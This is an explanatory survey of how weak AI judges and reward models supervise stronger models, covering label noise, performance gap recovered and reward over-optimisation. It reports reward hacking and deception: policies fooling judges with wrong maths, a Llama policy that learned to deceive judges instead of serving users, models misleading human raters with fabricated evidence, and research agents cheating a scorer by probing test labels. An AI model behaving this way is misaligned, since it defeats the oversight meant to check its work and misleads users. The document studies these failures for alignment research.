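The student is the model that trains on the judge's labels, whether it is a policy or a reward model. It can surpass the judge partly because the judge's mistakes on different pairs can cancel out, and partly because it already knows a great deal from pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The judge's labels then only have to point to something the student can already recognise,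 and labels that are right somewhat more often than not may be enough.

### Random errors

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. The judge reproduces a person's verdict but flips it with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. The stored label then favours A with probability

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

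If the judge flips a fraction $e$ of the labels, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$, so it keeps its sign as long as $e$ is below one half. For example, if everyone prefers A and the judge flips one label in five, A's lead falls from 50 points to 30.

The student has to detect this smaller lead through the noise of sampling. With $n$ labels on pairs of the same kind, the typical error in the observed share is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the lead to be $k$ times as large as that error, the developer needs

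$$n = \frac{k^2}{4(1-2e)^2\left(p-\frac12\right)^2}$$

labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

The largest and smallest judges that Lee and colleagues tested agreed with human labels 78% and 62.7% of the time. If the human labels are correct and every disagreement is a random flip, then $e$ is 0.22 for the large judge and 0.373 for the small one, which makes $1-2e$ equal to 0.56 and 0.254. The developer therefore needs $(0.56/0.254)^2$, or about five, times as many labels from the small judge. This is often practical, since generating pairs and running a small judge take little compute. It becomes impractical as accuracy approaches 50%, because a judge that is right 51% of the time needs 2,500 times as many labels as a perfect one.

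Experiments with wrong labels roughly match the formula. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random in Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, then trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa, a small older model, and when 33% were wrong for Gemma 2 2B. For slight preferences, the formula predicts that the gap halves at 25%. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the scores still weren't random, because they had a correlation of 0.39 with the length of the answer.

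*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test in which arbitrary labels replaced some of the real ones. The reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with a quarter of its labels arbitrary, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. An arbitrary label can be right by chance, so fewer than half the labels were wrong when half were arbitrary. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety, which is a problem for weak judges because they make the most mistakes on difficult questions.

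### Systematic errors

Two judges can both agree with people on 75% of pairs but make different kinds of errors. An erratic judge might flip a random quarter of its verdicts. A biased judge might pick the worse answer whenever that answer flatters the user, which happens in a quarter of pairs, and be right on the rest.

Suppose the student can pool 11 labels on pairs of one kind. With the erratic judge, the majority of those labels is wrong about 3% of the time. With 101 labels, it is wrong less than once in a million. With the biased judge, the majority on flattering pairs is always wrong, however many labels there are. A student that fits its labels perfectly will approach 100% accuracy under the erratic judge and 75% under the biased one. Many developers measure only the agreement rate, which is the same for both judges.

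Much milder biases also survive training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias shared by raters that moves the probability of a preference from 50% to 53%. Detecting a bias that small takes about a thousand labels on that one kind of pair. But if the two answers are equally good and start out equally likely, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the favoured one $(0.53/0.47)^{10}$, or about 3.3, times as likely as the other.

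*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found a bias of this kind in a real judge. A Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A reward model fitted to the verdicts scored each answer on a written list of behaviours and learned a weight for each one. The weight for sycophancy was positive, meaning that sycophancy raised an answer's score. Nobody would have seen this in an ordinary reward model, which has no separate weight for sycophancy. With a list, the developer can prevent the weight for an undesirable behaviour from rising above zero, but only if that behaviour is on the list.

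Human labels have the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some surface features were more common in answers people preferred than in answers they rejected. When the researchers varied only these features, models trained to predict preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a simplified setting, training only a final layer on top of a frozen student. In one version the wrong labels were pure noise, and in the second they came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce every mistake. Students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. Real judges fall somewhere between these versions, and a judge that shares training data and mistakes with the policy is closer to the second version.

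*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It trained a small model to predict human ratings from the scores of several judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random noise in 30% of them, the model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. Consistent shifts and a squeezed rating scale did more damage, lowering the figure to below 40% when half the ratings were affected. The comparison is loose because the amounts of corruption differed.

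A developer with several hundred human labels can roughly tell which kind of error dominates by training the reward model on a quarter, half and then all of the judge's labels, and measuring its agreement with the human labels each time. If agreement is still rising at the end, more labels from the same judge should help. If it levels off well below what a good human rater would achieve, the judge's systematic errors are the likely cause, and the human labels are better used to correct them. Mixing the human labels in with the judge's is a poor way to do that. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from methods that explicitly correct for the judge's bias.

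### Google's comparison of large and small judges

Lee and colleagues used models that are now very old, but their study has an advantage over the later ones discussed here, because people rated the trained policies. Each policy started as PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in its family, fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. Judges of different sizes labelled pairs of summaries. People then compared summaries from the trained policies with those from the baseline, the same fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

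| Source of labels | Agreement with human labels | How often people preferred the policy to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | not tested |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% |
| People | – | 73% |

The agreement figures come only from pairs on which the human rater was confident, so they are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pairs. In a direct comparison, people chose the policy trained on the large judge's labels exactly as often as the one trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels beat the baseline 63% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 64%. The AI labels did better on harmlessness, where people rated 88% of that policy's replies harmless, against 76% with human labels and 64% for the baseline.

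The small judge agreed with people far less than the large one did but trained almost as good a policy (68%, compared with 71%). This is what one would expect if its errors were mostly random and there were plenty of labels. The difference between the policies wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show that the judges were equally useful. The p-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a loss of about six points. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their labels agreed with people, and the one with better labels won significantly more often.

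The small judge was also not clearly weaker than the policy. The two were the same size and came from the same base model, but the judge was trained to follow instructions, while the policy was trained to summarise. The judge may have been slightly worse at writing summaries, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy is much stronger than its judge.

### Labels from much smaller models

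Later work used judges that were plainly less capable than the policy. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, to label answers for policies with 1.3 to 13 billion. They trained OPT-125M on part of Anthropic's human comparisons, then used it to label the remaining pairs. They trained one policy on those labels by direct preference optimisation, and a second policy on the original human labels for the same pairs.

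The policies trained on OPT-125M's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. This held for newer policies such as Mistral 7B, for summaries as well as dialogue, and even when OPT-125M had learned from only a sixteenth of the data. Among larger judges, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B gave similar results, and GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human labels, sometimes did worse.

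No people rated the finished policies. Tao and Li instead treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts. It chose each about half the time, but with so few prompts the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

The human labels also matter more here than the title suggests. OPT-125M learned people's preferences from thousands of their verdicts, so it acted as a small reward model that extended those verdicts to new pairs. That is a useful way to save money on labels, but it is weaker evidence for using a judge whose only information about what people value comes from a prompt.

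Tao and Li's analysis casts doubt on how much the labels mattered. OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Training on all of its labels raised the policy's gold-standard score by 2.61 points over the untouched pretrained model. Training only on the pairs where it contradicted the human label raised the score by 1.79 points, more than two-thirds as much. This is partly because the responses in these pairs were close in quality, and the gold-standard judge sided with OPT-125M on 44.3% of them. It is probably also because almost any fine-tuning on sensible dialogue improves a raw pretrained model. Since labels that always contradicted the human ones worked this well, the experiment is weak evidence about how accurate labels need to be.

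Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, which appeared at the ICLR conference, improved on this method by giving more weight to the labels that the judge was sure of. If the judge gives its chosen answer a probability $q$ of being the better one, the weight on that pair is

$$C = 2\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

A verdict at 55% gets a weight of 0.1 and a verdict at 90% gets 0.8. These weights make sense if the judge's probabilities are accurate, because its chance of error on the pair is then $e = 1 - q$ and the weight equals $1 - 2e$, the factor by which random errors shrink the signal.

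The judges were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which agreed with human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on 30% of the human labels and then labelled the other 70% of the pairs for a policy with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over four sets of prompts, that policy beat its starting model 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a policy trained on all the human labels. In another test, a policy trained using a judge that had learned from 20% of the human labels matched one trained on the full set.

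The reservations about Tao and Li's study also apply here, because the judges had trained on human labels, reward models scored the outcome, and each result comes from a single training run. The baselines may also have been unequal. Each policy was scored by its win rate over its starting model, which had itself imitated the answers that either the judge or people preferred. If people chose better answers to imitate, the policy trained on their labels had a stronger opponent to beat. With the Qwen models, the judge's lead over human labels on Anthropic's data also shrank as the policy grew, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 7.3 at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues point out that a larger policy starts from a higher level and has less room to improve, but the trend is not encouraging for anyone whose judge is much weaker than the model it trains.

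Burns and colleagues had tried something similar, keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Most of Afzali and colleagues' judges were in the range where a benefit would be expected. Confidence weights also don't protect against confident mistakes. The biased judge in the earlier example would be certain about the flattering answers, so its worst labels would get the largest weights.

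### Where the gains from AI feedback come from

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a weak judge's labels will add much. In many published recipes, the policy first imitates answers from a teacher model and then trains on preference labels from a different model, the judge. The teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the judge GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's labels seemed to help a great deal, raising most policies' win rates by more than 10 points.

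Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the answers as well as judge them. Policies that only imitated GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, did as well as or better than those that went through the full recipe, so GPT-4's labels added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude filled both roles. The model that judged the training pairs also evaluated the finished policies, which should have favoured training on its preferences, so the result is stronger than it first looks.

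On this account, the labels mostly transferred some of GPT-4's ability to policies that had learned from a worse model. A weak judge has no extra ability to transfer to a stronger model, so it can help only on tasks where it can recognise good answers that it couldn't write.

This evidence doesn't settle the question, however. Each training pair set the teacher's answer against the policy's own. When GPT-4 was the teacher, its answer was probably better nearly every time, so the labels would have carried little information. Lee and colleagues also report a contrary result. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as judge and starting policy, and the judge scored answers directly during training. People preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so at least some of the benefit came from the model's ability to tell its better answers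 from its worse ones.

### Performance gap recovered

Beating a baseline shows that weak labels are better than nothing, but not how much the student loses by learning from them instead of from correct ones. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure for this, performance gap recovered (PGR). It needs the accuracy of the weak supervisor, the accuracy of a student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same student when it trains on correct labels:

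$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 62%, then PGR is 2/20, or 0.10. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues tested pairs of models from the GPT-4 family, some of which differed by many orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They trained each supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those new labels. On 22 sets of language questions, such as whether a statement follows from a passage, the strongest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded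 the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differed from the label, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the models furthest apart in compute.

The students did worst on the task closest to the concern here, which was learning to be reward models from OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons. They recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a much weaker supervisor, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen every label once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. First training the student on the text of the answers, without labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training when accuracy peaked brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but finding the peak required the correct labels, which a developer who relies on a weak judge won't have.

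Tao and Li argue that accuracy on human preference labels is a questionable measure because the labels are so noisy. But random noise in the test labels can't explain a low PGR, because it pulls all three accuracies towards 50% by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. Consistent quirks in the human labels could explain some of it, since the ceiling model learns those quirks and the student can't. The two studies may not conflict. A reward model with a PGR of 0.10 is barely more accurate than its judge, but in Tao and Li's test even contradictory labels produced a decent policy.

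More hopefully, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But they warn that this may not last, because their students had little experience of predicting what a smaller model would say. Future models may be very good at predicting their supervisors' verdicts, and a student that predicts them perfectly has a PGR of zero.

### An automated search for better methods

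In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

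Several of the successful methods relied heavily on the student's own judgments. One, with a PGR of 0.78, first asked the untrained student which answer in each pair was better, using several prompts and both answer orders. It then estimated how reliable the supervisor's label was on each pair from each model's confidence and whether the two agreed. It used these estimates to calculate corrected labels, which followed the student's judgment where the supervisor seemed unreliable. The student was trained on the corrected labels, and the process was repeated twice with the improved student.

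The results transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

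The team tried the label-correction method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's real training system. The gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. When the researchers asked the untrained model to choose between answers, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect their way of asking was too simple, since they recorded only the model's immediate choice of A or B and never let it reason first. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

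The 0.97 calls for some caution even for small models, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Their search therefore used correct labels that a developer with only a weak judge would not have. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, and the transfer to mathematics suggests that the improvement was real. But the 0.97 is still an estimate of how well the best method performs when it is chosen using the correct labels.

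These methods are also better suited to facts than to values. If the student's own opinion overrides the judge's label on whether a proof is valid, the labels probably improve. If it overrides the label on how frank to be with a grieving user, this trains the student on preferences it picked up from its pretraining text and reduces the judge's influence. The approach worked on the chat data because the student already tended to prefer the answers people liked, and it gives no protection where the student prefers answers they dislike.

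### When the preference data change

Most of these experiments test the student on the same kind of data it trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested what happens to a reward model when the data change. They used three sets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On each set, a small supervisor (Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B) trained on half of the original labels and then relabelled the other half for a student with 8 billion parameters. They then tested each student on new pairs from its own set and on pairs from the other two sets of the same type.

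On the set it was trained on, the average student fell 1.01 points short of a model trained on the original labels. On the other sets, it fell 6.37 points short of a model trained directly on those sets. Most of this larger loss came from the change of set, although the paper's title could suggest that the weak labels caused it. A student trained on the first set's original labels still fell 5.22 points short on the other sets. The weak labels accounted for only the remaining 1.15 points, about the same as the loss they caused on the first set.

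The averages hide some much worse cases. Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, a set of graded comparisons with long prompts, scored as follows on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the prompts and answers are much shorter:

| Model | Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, trained on HelpSteer3 | 53.0% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's HelpSteer3 labels | 54.4% |
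| Student trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels | 61.0% |
| Student trained on Anthropic's original labels | 72.6% |

Here the weak labels lowered the score by 6.6 points, and the change of data lowered it by another 11.7. The same weakly supervised student had scored 75.7% on its own data, so a developer who tested it only there would have had no warning of the further drop.

Le and colleagues reduced the average performance loss from weak labels on new data from 1.15 points to 0.23 by penalising the student whenever its internal representation of an answer drifted too far from that of the original pretrained model. The penalty added about 14% to the training time in one typical run and did not reduce the much larger loss from the change of data itself.

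Their results also show how PGR can mislead when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. On UltraFeedback, whose "original" labels come from GPT-4, the Qwen supervisor scored 76.97%, the ceiling was 77.43% and the student scored 76.56%. The student was less than half a point worse than its supervisor, yet its PGR was −0.89. A developer should look at the three accuracies as well as the PGR.

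For the earlier studies, this means that success on familiar data is a poor guide to success elsewhere. Tao and Li, and Afzali and colleagues, drew their training and test prompts from the same collections, so their policies never faced a change like the one from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data. Wen and colleagues included preferences from other sources in their test, but the agents could tune their methods against that test. This is a reason to have the judge label a wide range of prompts, which a cheap judge makes affordable. It isn't a reason to prefer human labels from a single narrow source, since those transferred almost as badly. But even a wide range of prompts doesn't stop the reward model from becoming less accurate as the policy's answers change.

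## Training continuously against a weak judge

In most of the experiments so far, the labels existed before training began, so the policy could not affect which answers the judge saw. In reinforcement learning it can, because the judge, or a reward model fitted to its verdicts, scores whatever the policy writes during training. If the judge rewards something it shouldn't, the policy will tend to learn to produce it.

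### How rare errors become common

Suppose one answer in a thousand cites an invented study, and the judge scores such answers one point above otherwise equal ones. A developer who measures agreement on 500 pairs will see about one such answer, which will barely change the agreement rate. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the odds of citing an invented study by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of its answers cite one.

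Real training moves towards this point gradually. Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. With 1,000 prompts per step, about eight of the 8,000 answers cite an invented study, and most of those score higher than the rest of their group. The next step produces slightly more of them, and their number grows faster as they appear in more groups. Random errors mostly slow training down, because they aren't tied to any feature that the policy could repeat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a pass-or-fail judge favours a flawed answer over a correct one, even when both earn the same reward.

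Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths. The judge saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and the reward was its confidence that the answer was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The judge could miss simple arithmetic errors. One with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that got every earlier step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

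None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge probably caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct rewards.

### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This gold-standard model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its labels, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against them. As training went on, the smaller model's score kept climbing,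 while the gold-standard score rose, peaked and fell. The gold-standard score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality over the starting model, in standard deviations, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from that model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes take over. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but $\beta$ already stands for the penalty's weight.) The slope is zero at

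$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad R(d^*) = \gamma d^*.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the peak is at $d^* = e^2$, about 7.4, which is a divergence of about 55. There the policy is 1.48 standard deviations better than when it started. The gain falls to 0.88 by $d = 15$ and to about zero by $d = 20$.

Small changes in $\gamma$ have a large effect on the peak. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the peak comes at a divergence of 16 and the gain there is only 1.01. In the experiments, smaller reward models had a larger $\gamma$ but almost the same $\alpha$, so training against a weak reward model starts about as well as training against a strong one, but peaks earlier and at a lower gain. Early progress is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good enough.

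A reward model can also pick the best of $n$ answers without training the policy. The formula is then $R(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike any the reward model was fitted on. Well-behaved noise alone would make true quality rise more slowly than the score, but would never make it fall. They also found that penalizing the policy for diverging from its starting point acted much like stopping early. The policy didn't move as far, but it was no better at any given distance.

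Refitting the reward model on fresh labels should help more. If the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and refits before each one, the formula gains the term $\gamma d \ln k$. In the example above, two rounds would raise the improvement at $d = 7.4$ from 1.48 to 2.50. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the labels are correct, as they were by definition in this experiment. When the labels come from a weak judge, refitting keeps the reward model close to the judge, but the policy can still exploit the judge's own errors.

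### What later work has changed

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The decline remained after correcting for answer length.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

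$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Those tests involved selecting or reweighting existing answers rather than reinforcement learning.

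Logarithms grow slowly, so by this rule a hundredfold increase in labels, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. A weak judge is attractive mainly because its labels are cheap, but collecting more of them fairly soon adds little.

More recent experiments show the same decline with newer judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions. The judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate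 medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Training mostly exploited simple mistakes by the judge. In a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. GPT-4o-mini was "weak" only compared with the other judge, and may well have had more medical knowledge than the policy. Using the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers overall, either. Frontier models preferred the trained policy when they used the criteria, but preferred the model it had started from when they judged without them.

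### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with modern judges. Their gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to reason first by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

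The researchers then used these judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually over-optimised against it. Most eventually earned a perfect 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard score fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and generally allowed a higher peak, as expected from Gao and colleagues' curves, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. With that judge and the Llama policy, the researchers also tried four weights for the divergence penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold-standard score fell with all of them.

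By contrast, gold-standard scores kept rising for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they still fell, though less severely. The judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge before training did not predict these results. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Policies' gold-standard score late in training |
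|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.99 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.34 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.94 | high |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, and the policy would have failed. Two judges with nearly equal agreement scores, 85.99 and 85.94, led to opposite results. The agreement test used existing answers from a range of other models, so it could not measure how a judge would treat the unusual answers that hundreds of training steps produced.

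### A policy that deceived its judges

The high gold-standard scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to deceive judges into giving high marks, and it used the same approach in all 100 examples they inspected.

This approach also fooled judges much stronger than the one used in training. The gold-standard judge was roughly 30 times the size of the training judge and had instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score. The policy still fooled it after the researchers had rewritten those instructions several times. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. On the creative writing questions in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash,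 about 90% of the time. That placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar approach and scored about as well as OpenAI's o3. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

The small reasoning judges had probably copied the gold-standard judge's reasoning, including its weaknesses, so answers that fooled them also fooled it. Judges that had learned to reason without imitating it had different weaknesses, and the gold-standard judge could recognize answers that exploited those. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate a reward model, and this looks like such a case. The policy had learned to exploit the gold-standard judge as well, so the gold-standard score never fell.

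The study has important limits. No people rated the policies' answers, and the model that provided the gold-standard scores was easy to deceive. The researchers also didn't measure whether each judge was worse than its policy at the tasks. The smallest judges probably were, but Qwen3 14B was probably better than Llama 3.1 8B. And the judges were trained on a stronger model's scores, which a frontier lab can't obtain. An untrained Qwen3 4B is closer to what such a lab would have. When it was used as a reasoning judge, the scores it gave rose quickly, but the gold-standard scores improved only a little.

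### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A judge can also be accurate and still teach the policy very little. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives 0.501 to every good answer and 0.500 to every bad one ranks them all correctly but provides almost no training signal.

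Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise using the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers to the same prompt. They proved that the time training needs to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this lower limit on the time.

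In one set of experiments, a large reward model supplied the true scores and the policy was Pythia 2.8B. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores close together, with a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inaccurate reward model could even improve the policy more than training on the true scores. With longer training, policies trained on the inaccurate models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, as measured by the true scores.

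Accuracy still matters, but the judge has to be accurate on the policy's own answers. The reward model fitted only to other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs of such answers and on 59% of pairs of the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. They also showed that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another, because it may give the second policy's answers very similar scores. A judge that trained last year's model well could therefore give nearly everything this year's model writes an 8 out of 10. Training would then slow down, and the few remaining differences in score might reflect the judge's quirks more than the quality of the answers.

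### People as the weaker judge

People can also be the weaker judge if they lack the time or knowledge to check what a model writes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human feedback made models correct more often or only more convincing.

A policy based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. A second policy wrote programs. Both were trained with rewards from automatic stand-ins for human approval. The stand-ins for the story task were a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, the stand-in was a pass on the two easiest tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes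 to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

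Training barely improved the policies' accuracy. Afterward, they fabricated more convincing evidence about the stories. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policies misled people far less often.

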